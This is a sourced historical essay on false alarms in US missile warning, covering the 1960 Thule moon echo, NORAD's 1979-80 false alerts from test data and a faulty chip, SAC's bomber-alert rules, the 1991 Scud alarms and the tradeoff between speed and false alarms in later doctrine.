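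Somebody also turned off the alarms on the main search radars, most likely because operators had trouble tuning the equipment. This eliminated the false alarms, but it made operators responsible for detection again, even though the alarms had been installed because of their lapses.

### What the radars at Thule measured

Lincoln Laboratory's experience with the DEW Line helped set the parameters of the search radar for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a network of three sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Ray's *History of BMEWS*, a study for the U.S. Air Force's Air Defense Command, summarises the requirement that the Air Force issued in November 1957, which called for the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The summary does not mention the moon.

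Thule had four search radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar swept its beams from side to side in two flat fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of Russia would normally cross the lower fan and then, within a minute or two, the upper one. A computer could use the missile's position, course and speed to estimate its path and predict its landing point to within 300 miles.

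The results went to NORAD's combat operations centre in Colorado Springs. The display there was designed to show the predicted launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, and an alarm level, of which five was the highest in 1960. Ray does not explain what evidence each level required, but the alarm that October reached level five with no predicted impacts.

The original plan also included tracking radars to follow individual objects and help reduce the false-alarm rate. The Defense Department capped the cost of Thule, Clear and the NORAD display at $822.7 million, and the Air Force responded by postponing the trackers and cutting the search radars from three fans to two. The cap therefore raised the risk of false alarms, whether or not the officials who set it realized this. Work on Thule's first tracker began in October 1960 and finished the following July.

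### The alarm of 5 October

Thule had been in service for less than a week. NORAD's historical summary for the first half of 1961 dates the site's initial operation to 30 September and fully automatic operation to 31 January. About 700 employees of RCA, the main contractor, were running the site and had not finished calibrating and testing the equipment.

On 5 October the rising moon entered the lower fan, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five. No impact predictions followed, so, according to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The moon reached the upper fan 20 minutes later. Since a Soviet missile would take only 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States, nothing that needed 20 minutes to climb from one fan to the other could be a missile. (At Thule's latitude the moon should take about an hour to climb that far, so either the interval is wrong or the echo registered well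 away from the centre of the beams.)

The officers could not wait for that evidence, because the system might give as little as 15 minutes' warning of a real attack. The missing impact prediction was the evidence they could use in time. In effect, they applied a confirmation rule that the alarm level did not include.

*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives much the same account. It says that moon echoes appeared in one of the Thule fans, that the system predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. SAC's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because SAC received the Thule data through NORAD. Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send the data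 to SAC directly.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Commonplace Facts (2025) describes nearly a thousand missiles flying over the North Pole, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the warning had a certainty of 99.9%, but notes that sources disagree about whether the people in charge calmly checked the system or felt "a sense of panic".

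A thousand missiles would have been about ten times the number that intelligence estimates gave the Soviet Union for 1960 when the Air Force planned the system. The figure of a thousand may have grown out of a count of messages. In his memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who arrived at Thule after the incident, says that the echoes swamped the site's computers and sent thousands of threat warnings to NORAD, although the echoes' angles and speeds did not match those of a missile. He is not always reliable. He writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's later underground headquarters, were shut for several hours, but in 1960 the centre was still a three-storey building at an air base.

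Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says that Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, became suspicious partly because Clear and Fylingdales could not confirm the contact. But neither site was working yet, as Clear began operating in 1961 and Fylingdales in 1963. The account still agrees that the computer could not produce an impact point.

Neither official history mentions 99.9% or any other probability of attack. Ray says that BMEWS sites with both kinds of radar would detect 99% of missile raids, but that is not the probability that an alarm is real. If a display did show 99.9%, it was very badly calibrated.

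The official accounts deserve more weight, though they have weaknesses. Ray was writing for the command that took over the radars, and Wainstein and colleagues may have relied on the same records. But both studies were classified, so the writers had little reason to reassure the public. The studies are a poor guide to the feelings of the officers, who may well have had some very unpleasant minutes before NORAD decided that the alarm was false.

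SAC could recall its bombers, as Wainstein and colleagues also note, so a false alarm in 1960 was less dangerous than the popular versions suggest. The worst likely result of mistaking the moon echoes for an attack was a large number of bombers in the air, with the risks that carried in a tense year.

### How the moon filter worked

Ray says only that a permanent "fix" kept moon echoes out of the computer, and Wainstein and colleagues call it "improved gating procedures". A gate accepts only signals within chosen limits. The DEW alarm had distance gates, which let through an echo only if it arrived during a set interval after each pulse. Such a gate could not reliably have kept out moon echoes, because a radar normally measures distance from the time since its latest pulse. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, roughly the limit of Thule's range, takes about 31 thousandths of a second to return.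 One from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, by which time the radar might have sent another 80 pulses, so the moon's echo looks like one from a much nearer object.

McManus gives the fullest description of the solution, which the staff called the Moon Gater. RCA engineers designed it to shift the receivers' frequency every second and a half. The staff turned it on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. An echo from the moon always returned one or two shifts after its pulse left, so the receiver was by then tuned to another frequency.

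McManus mentions only the receivers, but the transmitters must have changed frequency in step with them, or the radar would have missed the echoes from missiles as well. The radar would also have needed at least three frequencies, because with only two it would often have returned to the original one just in time to receive the moon's echo.

So the Gater discarded echoes according to how long they took to return, which is the clearest difference between the moon and a missile. It was certain to discard an echo only if the object was at least about 140,000 miles away. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range would be lost only if a shift fell during the 31 thousandths of a second between pulse and echo. That would happen to about 2% of pulses, and others would follow immediately, so the filter could not have hidden a missile.

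Engineers could easily have filtered by a worse property, such as direction. The DEW alarm had a circuit that silenced the bell when the antenna pointed towards a friendly radar, to avoid interference, so a bomber approaching from exactly that direction would not have rung it. A similar filter at Thule, ignoring the patch of sky around the moon, would have stopped the false alarms just as well but would also have hidden any missile crossing that patch.

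According to McManus, the Gater's shifting left the receivers somewhat detuned, and lights in the monitoring rooms routinely turned from green to yellow, meaning that a component was marginal. A detuned receiver picks up weak signals less well, so a missile with a faint echo was a little more likely to escape detection while the Gater was on. This had the same effect as raising the threshold slightly at certain hours, which anyone with an almanac could predict. Nothing suggests that the loss was large enough for an attacker to exploit, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of it.

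### Who approved it

None of the three accounts names the person who approved the Gater. RCA designed it and was still running the site, and the Air Defense Command did not take over from the Air Force's development command until January 1962. RCA and Air Force engineers most likely made the decision together. Wright says the fix took a few weeks, which would have left little time for wider consultation, and there is no sign that anyone asked SAC, the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a political leader.

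By contrast, expensive changes were clearly documented. Air Force headquarters approved Thule's single tracker in August 1960. When the Air Force later asked for $43 million to protect the radars against jamming, the secretary of defense allowed $28 million. Ray gives a date or sum for each of these decisions, but only one sentence to the moon filter. This suggests that the Air Force sent changes up the chain of command based on their cost, and that a cheap change could alter what counted as an attack without reaching anyone senior.

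Leaving the moon filter to engineers was reasonable, because they could show from physics that it would not discard a missile, and a president's opinion would have added nothing. They should still have told SAC about the loss of sensitivity, because its bombers depended on the warning. The episode is weaker evidence that engineers know which filters they need. The designers had allowed for meteors but overlooked the moon, and it was NORAD officers who noticed that something was missing from the alarm.

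The next false alarms at Thule came from vehicles near the reflectors and from test equipment. RCA and the Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the test equipment to shielded rooms, which removed false alarms without discarding any signals.

Satellites were harder to filter out because orbiting debris crossed both fans, as a missile would. In July 1961 Thule and Clear received a modification that stopped satellite data from raising alarms. Ray does not explain how it distinguished satellites from missiles. If it compared each object with a list of known satellites, which NORAD was compiling at the time, a new object would still have raised an alarm. If it discarded anything on an orbital path, it would also have discarded a weapon in orbit, and the Soviet Union began testing such weapons in the late 1960s. In 1961 an engineer could have explained exactly which objects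 the filter would ignore, but intelligence officers and SAC would have had to judge whether the Soviet Union might one day put a warhead among them.

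## NORAD's false alerts of 1979 and 1980

By 1979 NORAD had moved its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and was using infrared satellites as well as radar to watch for Soviet missiles. Between October 1979 and June 1980 four alarms went beyond the duty officers to senior commanders. Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), published that October, they reported that two of the four alarms were unrelated to anything the sensors had detected.

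### The conference ladder

The satellites compared the heat of a possible launch with heat patterns from earlier Soviet missiles, and other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant information. "Achieving this balance is a continuing problem," they added. They did not say who set the satellites' sensitivity.

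Four command posts watched the data: NORAD, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, their duty officers joined a missile display conference. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect the forces. The last step was a missile attack conference, which would include the president.

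| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Routine conferences, including those that officers held after moving or reconfiguring a sensor, rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980. Hart and Goldwater did not explain the increase. Marsh attributed a similar rise to the Joint Chiefs' revision of the criteria for calling these conferences, which may partly explain this one too.

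Few of these conferences can have concerned actual missiles. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter dated 13 June 1980, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year (Brown, 1980). He wrote that duty officers usually dismissed the tests quickly because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction. Even a perfect launch detector would have reported these tests, so the officers would still have had about one launch a week to assess.

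Under the cost rule, the threshold should rise with each step of the ladder. Suppose a needless telephone call between duty officers does 1 unit of harm, needlessly sending up command aircraft does 100, and a mistaken nuclear attack does a million, as much as missing a real one. The officers should then confer when the probability of attack reaches one in a million, and the aircraft should take off at about one in 10,000. The president should not launch below 50%. The satellites' engineers can therefore accept thousands of harmless signals a year without making nuclear war by mistake much more likely.

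This works only if better evidence arrives between one step and the next. Ground radars normally supplied it some minutes after satellites detected the launch. An attack by land-based missiles would have left time for all three conferences, but one from a submarine near the coast might not have. Also, because no attack came, the counts cover only false alarms and cannot show how often the duty officers would have dismissed a real attack.

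SAC had its own threshold. Its duty controller could order bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for any conference, and before June 1980 his instructions were to do so on any indication of a missile attack.

### A falling rocket and a Soviet exercise

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a real sensor detection. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The computer reported a launch and a predicted impact. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him of a launch off the Oregon coast. Odom wrote that the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

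The engineers at Thule had faced much the same problem with satellites in 1961. A rocket body leaving orbit is even harder to filter out because it descends through the atmosphere like a warhead.

The other sensor alarm came on the evening of 14 March 1980 in Washington (15 March in Greenwich Mean Time, the date most accounts use). The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The sensors reported them correctly, but the flight path of one produced an unusual "threat fan". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, uses this term for the range of places where a missile might land. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

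The conference lasted five minutes and ended when it became clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. The president's airborne command post, a converted airliner from which he could direct a nuclear war, had started to roll. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

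The officers could have prevented this alarm by waiting until most of the fan lay over North America, or until a few more seconds of tracking had narrowed it. But either threshold would also have delayed the alarm for a missile actually heading for Oregon, leaving the president's aircraft less time to get away. That lost time would have mattered more than the five minutes the false alarm took from a general's evening.

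### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was testing software on 427M, the same computer system that handled live warnings. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from a test reached the real warning displays. According to Brown's account, which Odom (1979) forwarded for the president to read in *NORAD False Alarm*, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was not real, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

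Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellite and radar data did not match their screens. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

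Other forces did respond. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to a headline on another Archive page, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, or with NORAD's briefing to Hart soon afterwards, in which officers said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The headline may have left out the word "no" by mistake.

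The best-known story about the 1979 alert may belong to a different alarm. In his memoirs Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, repeats an account from Brzezinski. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that the other sensors had detected nothing. The hour and the numbers fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and displays showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles.

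NORAD investigated for four months without establishing how the test data had escaped. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that his engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. It is clearer why such a mistake was possible, since NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre outside the mountain. At Thule, too, a spending limit had raised the risk of false alarms.

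### The faulty chip of 3 June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts so that they would notice if a line failed. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A minicomputer put NORAD's analysis into this format before transmission. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the minicomputer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

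A display at SAC first showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes the duty controller had ordered the crews of the alert bombers and tankers to start their engines. The display then cleared, and SAC's commander ordered the engines shut down but kept the crews aboard. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

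The Pentagon's screen stayed clear until twelve minutes after the start, when it showed 200 submarine missiles. The duty officer called a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards his screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all as having already landed. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes.

The officers had three reasons to doubt the alert. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The first reason amounts to a confirmation rule. The other two test whether the evidence makes sense, which no single sensor threshold can do. These tests might work less well against an accurate simulation, like the one that reached the screens in November.

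The Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say that he did so to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. This was a strange use of the procedure, because NORAD's commander could have ended the display conference by giving the same assessment. Other commands had orders that took effect when a threat assessment conference met, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The alarm itself ended 33 minutes after it began.

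The false missiles of 9 November and 3 June entered the system downstream of the sensors, so no detection threshold caused those alarms. If engineers had made every satellite and radar less sensitive, the same numbers would have appeared, and a real attack would have been harder to see. The table includes these two alarms alongside those from the falling rocket and the Soviet exercise, but adjusting the sensors could have prevented only the rocket and exercise alarms.

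### The fault returns

The chip had failed before. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum of 7 June, that SAC's screen had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. The alternate command centre had shown 9,000 at nearly the same time. Nobody acted because the displays were so brief, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The officers had in effect applied a threshold to how long a warning lasted, which was fairly safe because a real attack would have stayed on the screen.

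After 3 June NORAD installed what its staff called a software trap, a program change meant to recognise the error and stop false data from going out. Its engineers also set the computers up as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. They succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Brown wrote that the trap "did not immediately identify the error". Its designers had only a few days and a handful of false messages from which to predict the next one.

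On 6 June, SAC sounded the alarm again and the crews started their engines, even though everyone knew that NORAD's messages had been wrong three days earlier. The Defense Department had also arranged a permanent telephone line between NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon to override false displays, according to a 4 June fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent back to the department with two questions from Carter. The line did not prevent the second alert. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD officer's summary (Budura, 1980), puts the alarm at SAC two minutes after the first false display and NORAD's formal denial about 90 seconds after that. SAC's controller did not have to wait for an answer, because his instructions did not provide for one.

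The Pentagon handled the second alarm better than the first. It held a two-minute display conference and did not escalate further. The GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note written the same day, says that officers kept the alarm below that level. So Hart and Goldwater's count of four is almost certainly right.

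The evidence that the chip caused the false alerts was good but incomplete. A chip that only wrote 2s could not have produced the false counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or six on 6 June. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as the source of the fault, while the contractor, Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip was the cause. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

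### When to start the bombers

Brown defended SAC's response to both alarms. In the 1950s and 1960s some bombers were always in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, so those bombers could survive without warning. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, because warning had improved enough for them to take off in time. In a memorandum of 13 June, Brown wrote that SAC therefore had to raise their readiness "on any missile warning indication", however improbable the alarm looked afterwards. He had noted in an earlier memorandum that SAC did this "even when the data is known to be ambiguous".

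The arithmetic gives him some support. NORAD's staff thought that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, or roughly 250 times a century. Suppose a real attack comes once a century, and in one attack out of a hundred SAC's first sign would be a NORAD message with no sensor data to support it. Only one such message in 25,000 would then be real. But a false alarm did little harm, because crews practised starting their engines anyway, while missing a real one could mean losing the whole bomber force. If losing the bombers is more than 25,000 times as bad as a needless start, SAC was right to respond.

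That reckoning leaves out the risk that people would ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. Brown himself told Carter on 7 June that he was determined to prevent this. It also leaves out the Soviet reaction. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980, when reporters asked a Pentagon official whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, he could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

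The rule may also have been less automatic than Brown's memoranda of June suggest. In November NORAD's screens had shown more than 200 submarine missiles, yet by Brown's account no nuclear forces had gone on alert. Either SAC's controller had some discretion then, or SAC tightened the controller's instructions later, or Brown's account of November was incomplete.

SAC could easily reduce its false alarms because it already had better evidence. Satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data on submarine missiles straight to all four command posts, so SAC's controller had one display from the sensors and another from NORAD. Under the old instructions, a missile on either display was enough to alert the force. After June, according to Hart and Goldwater, he was told to compare the two "under most conditions" before alerting the force. They called the change interim and did not describe the exceptions.

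According to Budura's more specific summary, SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Under this rule, the bombers would not have started their engines on 3 or 6 June, because neither condition was met. They would still have started them for the Kuril missiles, which the sensors had detected.

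The new rule removed almost all the false alarms of one kind. If NORAD's equipment failed two or three times a year, for half an hour each time as on 3 June, and the sensors showed a possible threat about 138 times a year, the rate for early 1980, for ten minutes each time, the two would coincide about once in 40 years. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied these alarms, feared that false data might arrive during a Soviet missile test or a period of political tension. Such a coincidence would be more likely in a crisis, when both sides might be moving missiles, and people would be less inclined to wait.

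The change also made a missed attack slightly more likely. Comparing two screens takes some seconds, and the bombers had very few minutes to escape submarine missiles. If the direct lines failed, SAC would have to wait for NORAD's judgment. Hart and Goldwater called the old response prudent and did not object to the new rule, but they did not estimate how much delay it added.

Military officers made this change within days. The Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs, clarified the interim warning procedures in a message on 12 June and went over them with the commands by telephone on 13 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report to Brown dated 14 June, describes both steps. The government declassified the report in January 2025 but withheld the passage that set out the procedures. Also on 13 June, Brown told Carter that SAC had to respond to any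 warning. He may have meant only to explain what had happened, but the president could easily have read it as current policy.

Nothing in these records shows Carter choosing between the two rules. According to *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski 1980), Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the missiles on the display, which are engineering questions. He does not seem to have been asked how many needless alerts he would accept to protect the bombers, a question only a president could answer. Brown had also advised him that the Pentagon should make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity", so voters could not consider the question either.

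### Checks on outgoing messages

NORAD's other changes removed faults without making the system less sensitive to an attack. The routine line-check message had used the format of an attack warning with the numbers set to zero. It now reported only the state of the communications, so a stray digit could not turn it into a false warning. If a message giving numbers of missiles went out, an alarm sounded in NORAD's own command post.

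That alarm mattered because NORAD had not been able to see the false data it was sending, since its own screen received information by another route. The staff now had a display of outgoing messages, and the GAO reported that NORAD's commander had to release every warning. This requirement lets the commander stop a false warning, but it can also delay a true one.

NORAD's programmers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer performs a fixed calculation on each message and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two results, which will almost certainly differ if a faulty part has changed a digit on the way. The check catches only errors that enter after the first calculation, so it would not have caught the test data in November. It also rejects a real warning that becomes garbled, and the sender must then transmit it again.

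Until the engineers finished their work, NORAD used a backup computer with different hardware and software. The backup was less likely to produce a false alert, but it lacked some of the displays officers needed to assess a real attack in detail.

Hart and Goldwater raised a problem that none of these repairs addressed. On 3 June there had been "an air of confusion" even after the officers knew the data were false. The senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also doubted that checklists could cover every case, though they thought officers would badly need them under the pressure of a real attack. An enemy who could put false missiles on the screens might benefit even if no one believed they were real, because the officers might spend ten minutes looking for a broken computer.

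### Judging an attack and responding to it

The Air Force had recently reorganised its warning forces. SAC now managed and maintained the sensors, a separate command ran the communications, and NORAD's commander still ran the command post and interpreted the data. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to look after all the equipment. SAC was an obvious candidate, so they asked if it should also judge whether the country was under attack.

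Nobody the senators spoke to thought that responsibility for judging an attack should be combined with responsibility for responding to it. The usual argument was that the two tasks involve different considerations, and that both would fall in a few minutes of extreme pressure. The senators admitted that there had been little or no formal study of this, but they recommended keeping the responsibilities separate and asked the secretary of defense to report on the organisation by March 1981.

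The June alarms support the advice to separate the decision to start the bombers from the judgment reported to the president. SAC's commander could lose his bombers if the warning came late, and starting their engines needlessly did little harm, so he had good reason to want a low threshold. The same threshold would have been dangerous if his judgment had also decided what the president heard. Since NORAD did not own the bombers, it could reject the warning while SAC was starting engines. This division takes time, because two headquarters have to talk to each other. It also depends on the two having separate evidence. SAC's best protection against NORAD's faulty messages was the line that brought it data straight from the sensors.

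The White House considered doing its own study of accidental nuclear war. In July, Odom told a colleague that Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, thought it might help politically if the White House appeared to be in charge of one (Odom 1980, *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*). Odom noted that the Pentagon had already carried out a large study.

### The GAO's findings

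The GAO blamed the November and June alarms on procedural errors and on too few software checks on outgoing messages. It considered both kinds of alarm preventable. But it concluded that sensors could again falsely report launches, because no system can be built to cover every exception.

Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed the poor computers on the government's rules for buying them, which treated warning equipment like a payroll system, and they wanted an exemption. The GAO found no link between those rules and the failures. Buying the equipment had taken the normal 34 months, and the delays came afterwards, in developing the software and getting it to work. By 1981 the 427M system was five years late.

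The GAO attributed the delay to divided management and to a 1970 order from the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs that NORAD use standard military computers, which were not designed for real-time work. The machines had so little capacity that NORAD put off 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. NORAD's commanders had protested against part of the order, and had asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. The GAO recommended freeing NORAD from the standard computers, but the Joint Chiefs had the final say and had not agreed when the audit appeared in May 1981.

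## Two error standards in United States missile warning

The officers who rewrote the bomber rules in June 1980 left no public statement of how many false alarms they would accept in exchange for speed. U.S. Strategic Command, which had taken over the bombers and missiles from SAC, gave a partial answer on 26 September 2011 in Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual on detecting and reporting missile launches and nuclear explosions. The Nautilus Institute obtained a censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, by the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), quotes much of the text and explains its jargon.

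Hayes cautions that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since 2011, and no successor seems to be public. The closest later document is a directive from the U.S. Space Force (2022) on the duties of its warning squadrons. The squadrons' data now go to warning centres under U.S. Space Command as well as to NORAD. The squadrons must still supply "unambiguous" information, and they still handle strategic warning, theater warning or both. The division between strategic and theater warning has probably survived, though the detailed rules may have changed.

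### Unambiguous warning and assured warning

Strategic warning mainly concerns attacks on North America and goes to the president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian government and other users. According to the instruction, strategic warning leaves "little room for error", and the information must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Theater warning concerns shorter-range missiles fired at American forces or allies abroad. It tells the people in danger roughly where and when the missile will land.

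The drafters explained that commanders had adopted a strategy called "assured" warning because theater missiles arrive so soon. The commanders preferred "the most expedient reporting timeline" to unambiguous reports, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". "Assured" means that troops can be fairly sure of being warned of an attack, though much less sure that any given warning is real.

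The cost rule supports having two thresholds, because a false theater alarm sends troops to a bunker, where they usually lose some sleep, while a false strategic one might lead a president to fire nuclear missiles. But both kinds of warning rely on much of the same evidence. AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), an Air Force teaching text, describes how each Defense Support Program satellite spun six times a minute, sweeping a row of more than 6,000 heat-sensitive cells across the Earth. Every ten seconds, a cell passed over each hot spot and produced a signal in proportion to the spot's intensity. By 2011 newer infrared satellites had begun to join these. A control station at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado processed the data from both, sending theater reports over one network and strategic reports over another. Mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan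 could also receive data directly from the older satellites.

A crew that waits for one or two more sweeps can often tell a missile from a burning fuel depot, because the missile moves. Each sweep takes ten seconds. According to Lang (2016), in *SMDC History*, a Scud, a Soviet-designed short-range missile, lands less than ten minutes after it is detected. Passing the warning down to the troops takes some of that time, and in 1991 it meant telephone calls through the chain of command.

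### The Scud alarms of 1991

The Defense Support Program satellites were built to detect intercontinental missiles. According to U.S. Strategic Command's fact sheet *Theater Ballistic Missile Warning* (December 2011), engineers refined the detection software to find Scuds shortly before the air campaign against Iraq began in January 1991. A Scud is much smaller than an intercontinental missile and gives off less heat, so the software presumably had to consider fainter signals, and a larger number of harmless fires could produce signals that faint. In *General Kutyna Interview on Desert Storm* (Arends, 2012), General Donald Kutyna, who commanded both U.S. Space Command and NORAD, recalls working with Charles Horner, the air commander in the Gulf, to use the satellites for Scud warning.

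The result was at least 60 false alarms in the Kuwait theater, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Defense Department study. That count excludes phantom targets that Patriot batteries detected on their own radars. Because crews cancelled the alarms so quickly, the study judged that most came from misreading the satellites' first detections of heat. Bombs, flares and exploding weapons stores produced sudden heat. At least two alarms came instead from the signals of a radar that Scud units used to track weather balloons.

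Shortly after four in the morning on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, an alarm sent troops around Dhahran in Saudi Arabia into protective suits. Some reported missile impacts, and others reported collecting Scud fragments. About 250 staff of an army hospital sat in masks in the dark for two hours, and later heard that a radar had confused returning American B-52s with Scuds. The first real missile attack in the theater came on the evening of 20 January. An alarm can therefore prompt false eyewitness reports, so such reports don't necessarily confirm it independently.

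False alarms became less frequent after the first eight days. According to the study, better judgment or changed procedures may explain the drop. The count does not show whether the crews had learned to recognise bomb fires or were waiting longer before reporting.

Some false alarms came from real missiles that did not threaten the people warned. A Marine Corps review published on GulfLINK (1997) describes a warning that went to every base in the region although the Scuds were heading for Israel. In late December 1990, Space Command had also raised five false alarms, three of them caused by real Iraqi test launches. The sensors correctly detected these missiles. The mistake was in judging whom they threatened, and no change to the detection threshold would have prevented it.

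According to the same review, Marines who answered a survey said that false Scud alerts had gradually desensitised them, and by the start of the ground war many in the rear had stopped going to bunkers or putting on masks. That weakens the case for a very low threshold. Suppose a system detects 99% of missiles but four in ten people ignore its alarms. It protects about 59% of the people at risk. A system with a higher threshold that detects 90% of missiles, and whose alarms only one person in ten ignores, protects 81%. The Marines' behaviour had other causes too. Many did not know what the different signals meant, and GulfLINK's reviewers found that one camp had changed its signals during the war.

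After the war the Air Force built a centre in Colorado dedicated to theater warning, Attack and Launch Early Reporting to Theater (ALERT), which opened in March 1995. The 2011 fact sheet describes its warning as "assured". U.S. Space Command issued an instruction on theater warning in 1999, and U.S. Strategic Command replaced it with a classified directive, *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004). The 2011 instruction kept many of the directive's rules, in places word for word.

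None of these documents names the commander who first accepted more false alarms in exchange for speed. The instruction credits "theater commanders" collectively. The fact sheet describes what they wanted rather differently, saying that the war had shown the need for "a single, unambiguous report". It also promises troops "timely, unambiguous missile warning reports", three months after Strategic Command had put in writing that theater warning gave up unambiguous reporting for speed. "Unambiguous" may have meant only that commanders should receive one report instead of several conflicting ones, but a soldier reading the fact sheet would still have expected fewer false alarms than the doctrine allowed.

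### What "unambiguous" can mean

The instruction divides warning into three tasks: detecting an event against background noise, judging whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States, and notifying command centres. The noise it lists includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. According to the instruction, each task involves a relationship between how well the system performs and how often it produces anomalous reports. The relationship is "adjustable", but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". This relationship is the detection curve, and it applies to strategic warning as much as to theater warning.

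The same passage claims that crews achieve the best detection probability by recognising the features of real launches and "eliminating anomalous event reporting". If crews eliminated these reports by demanding stronger evidence, the probability of detection would fall.

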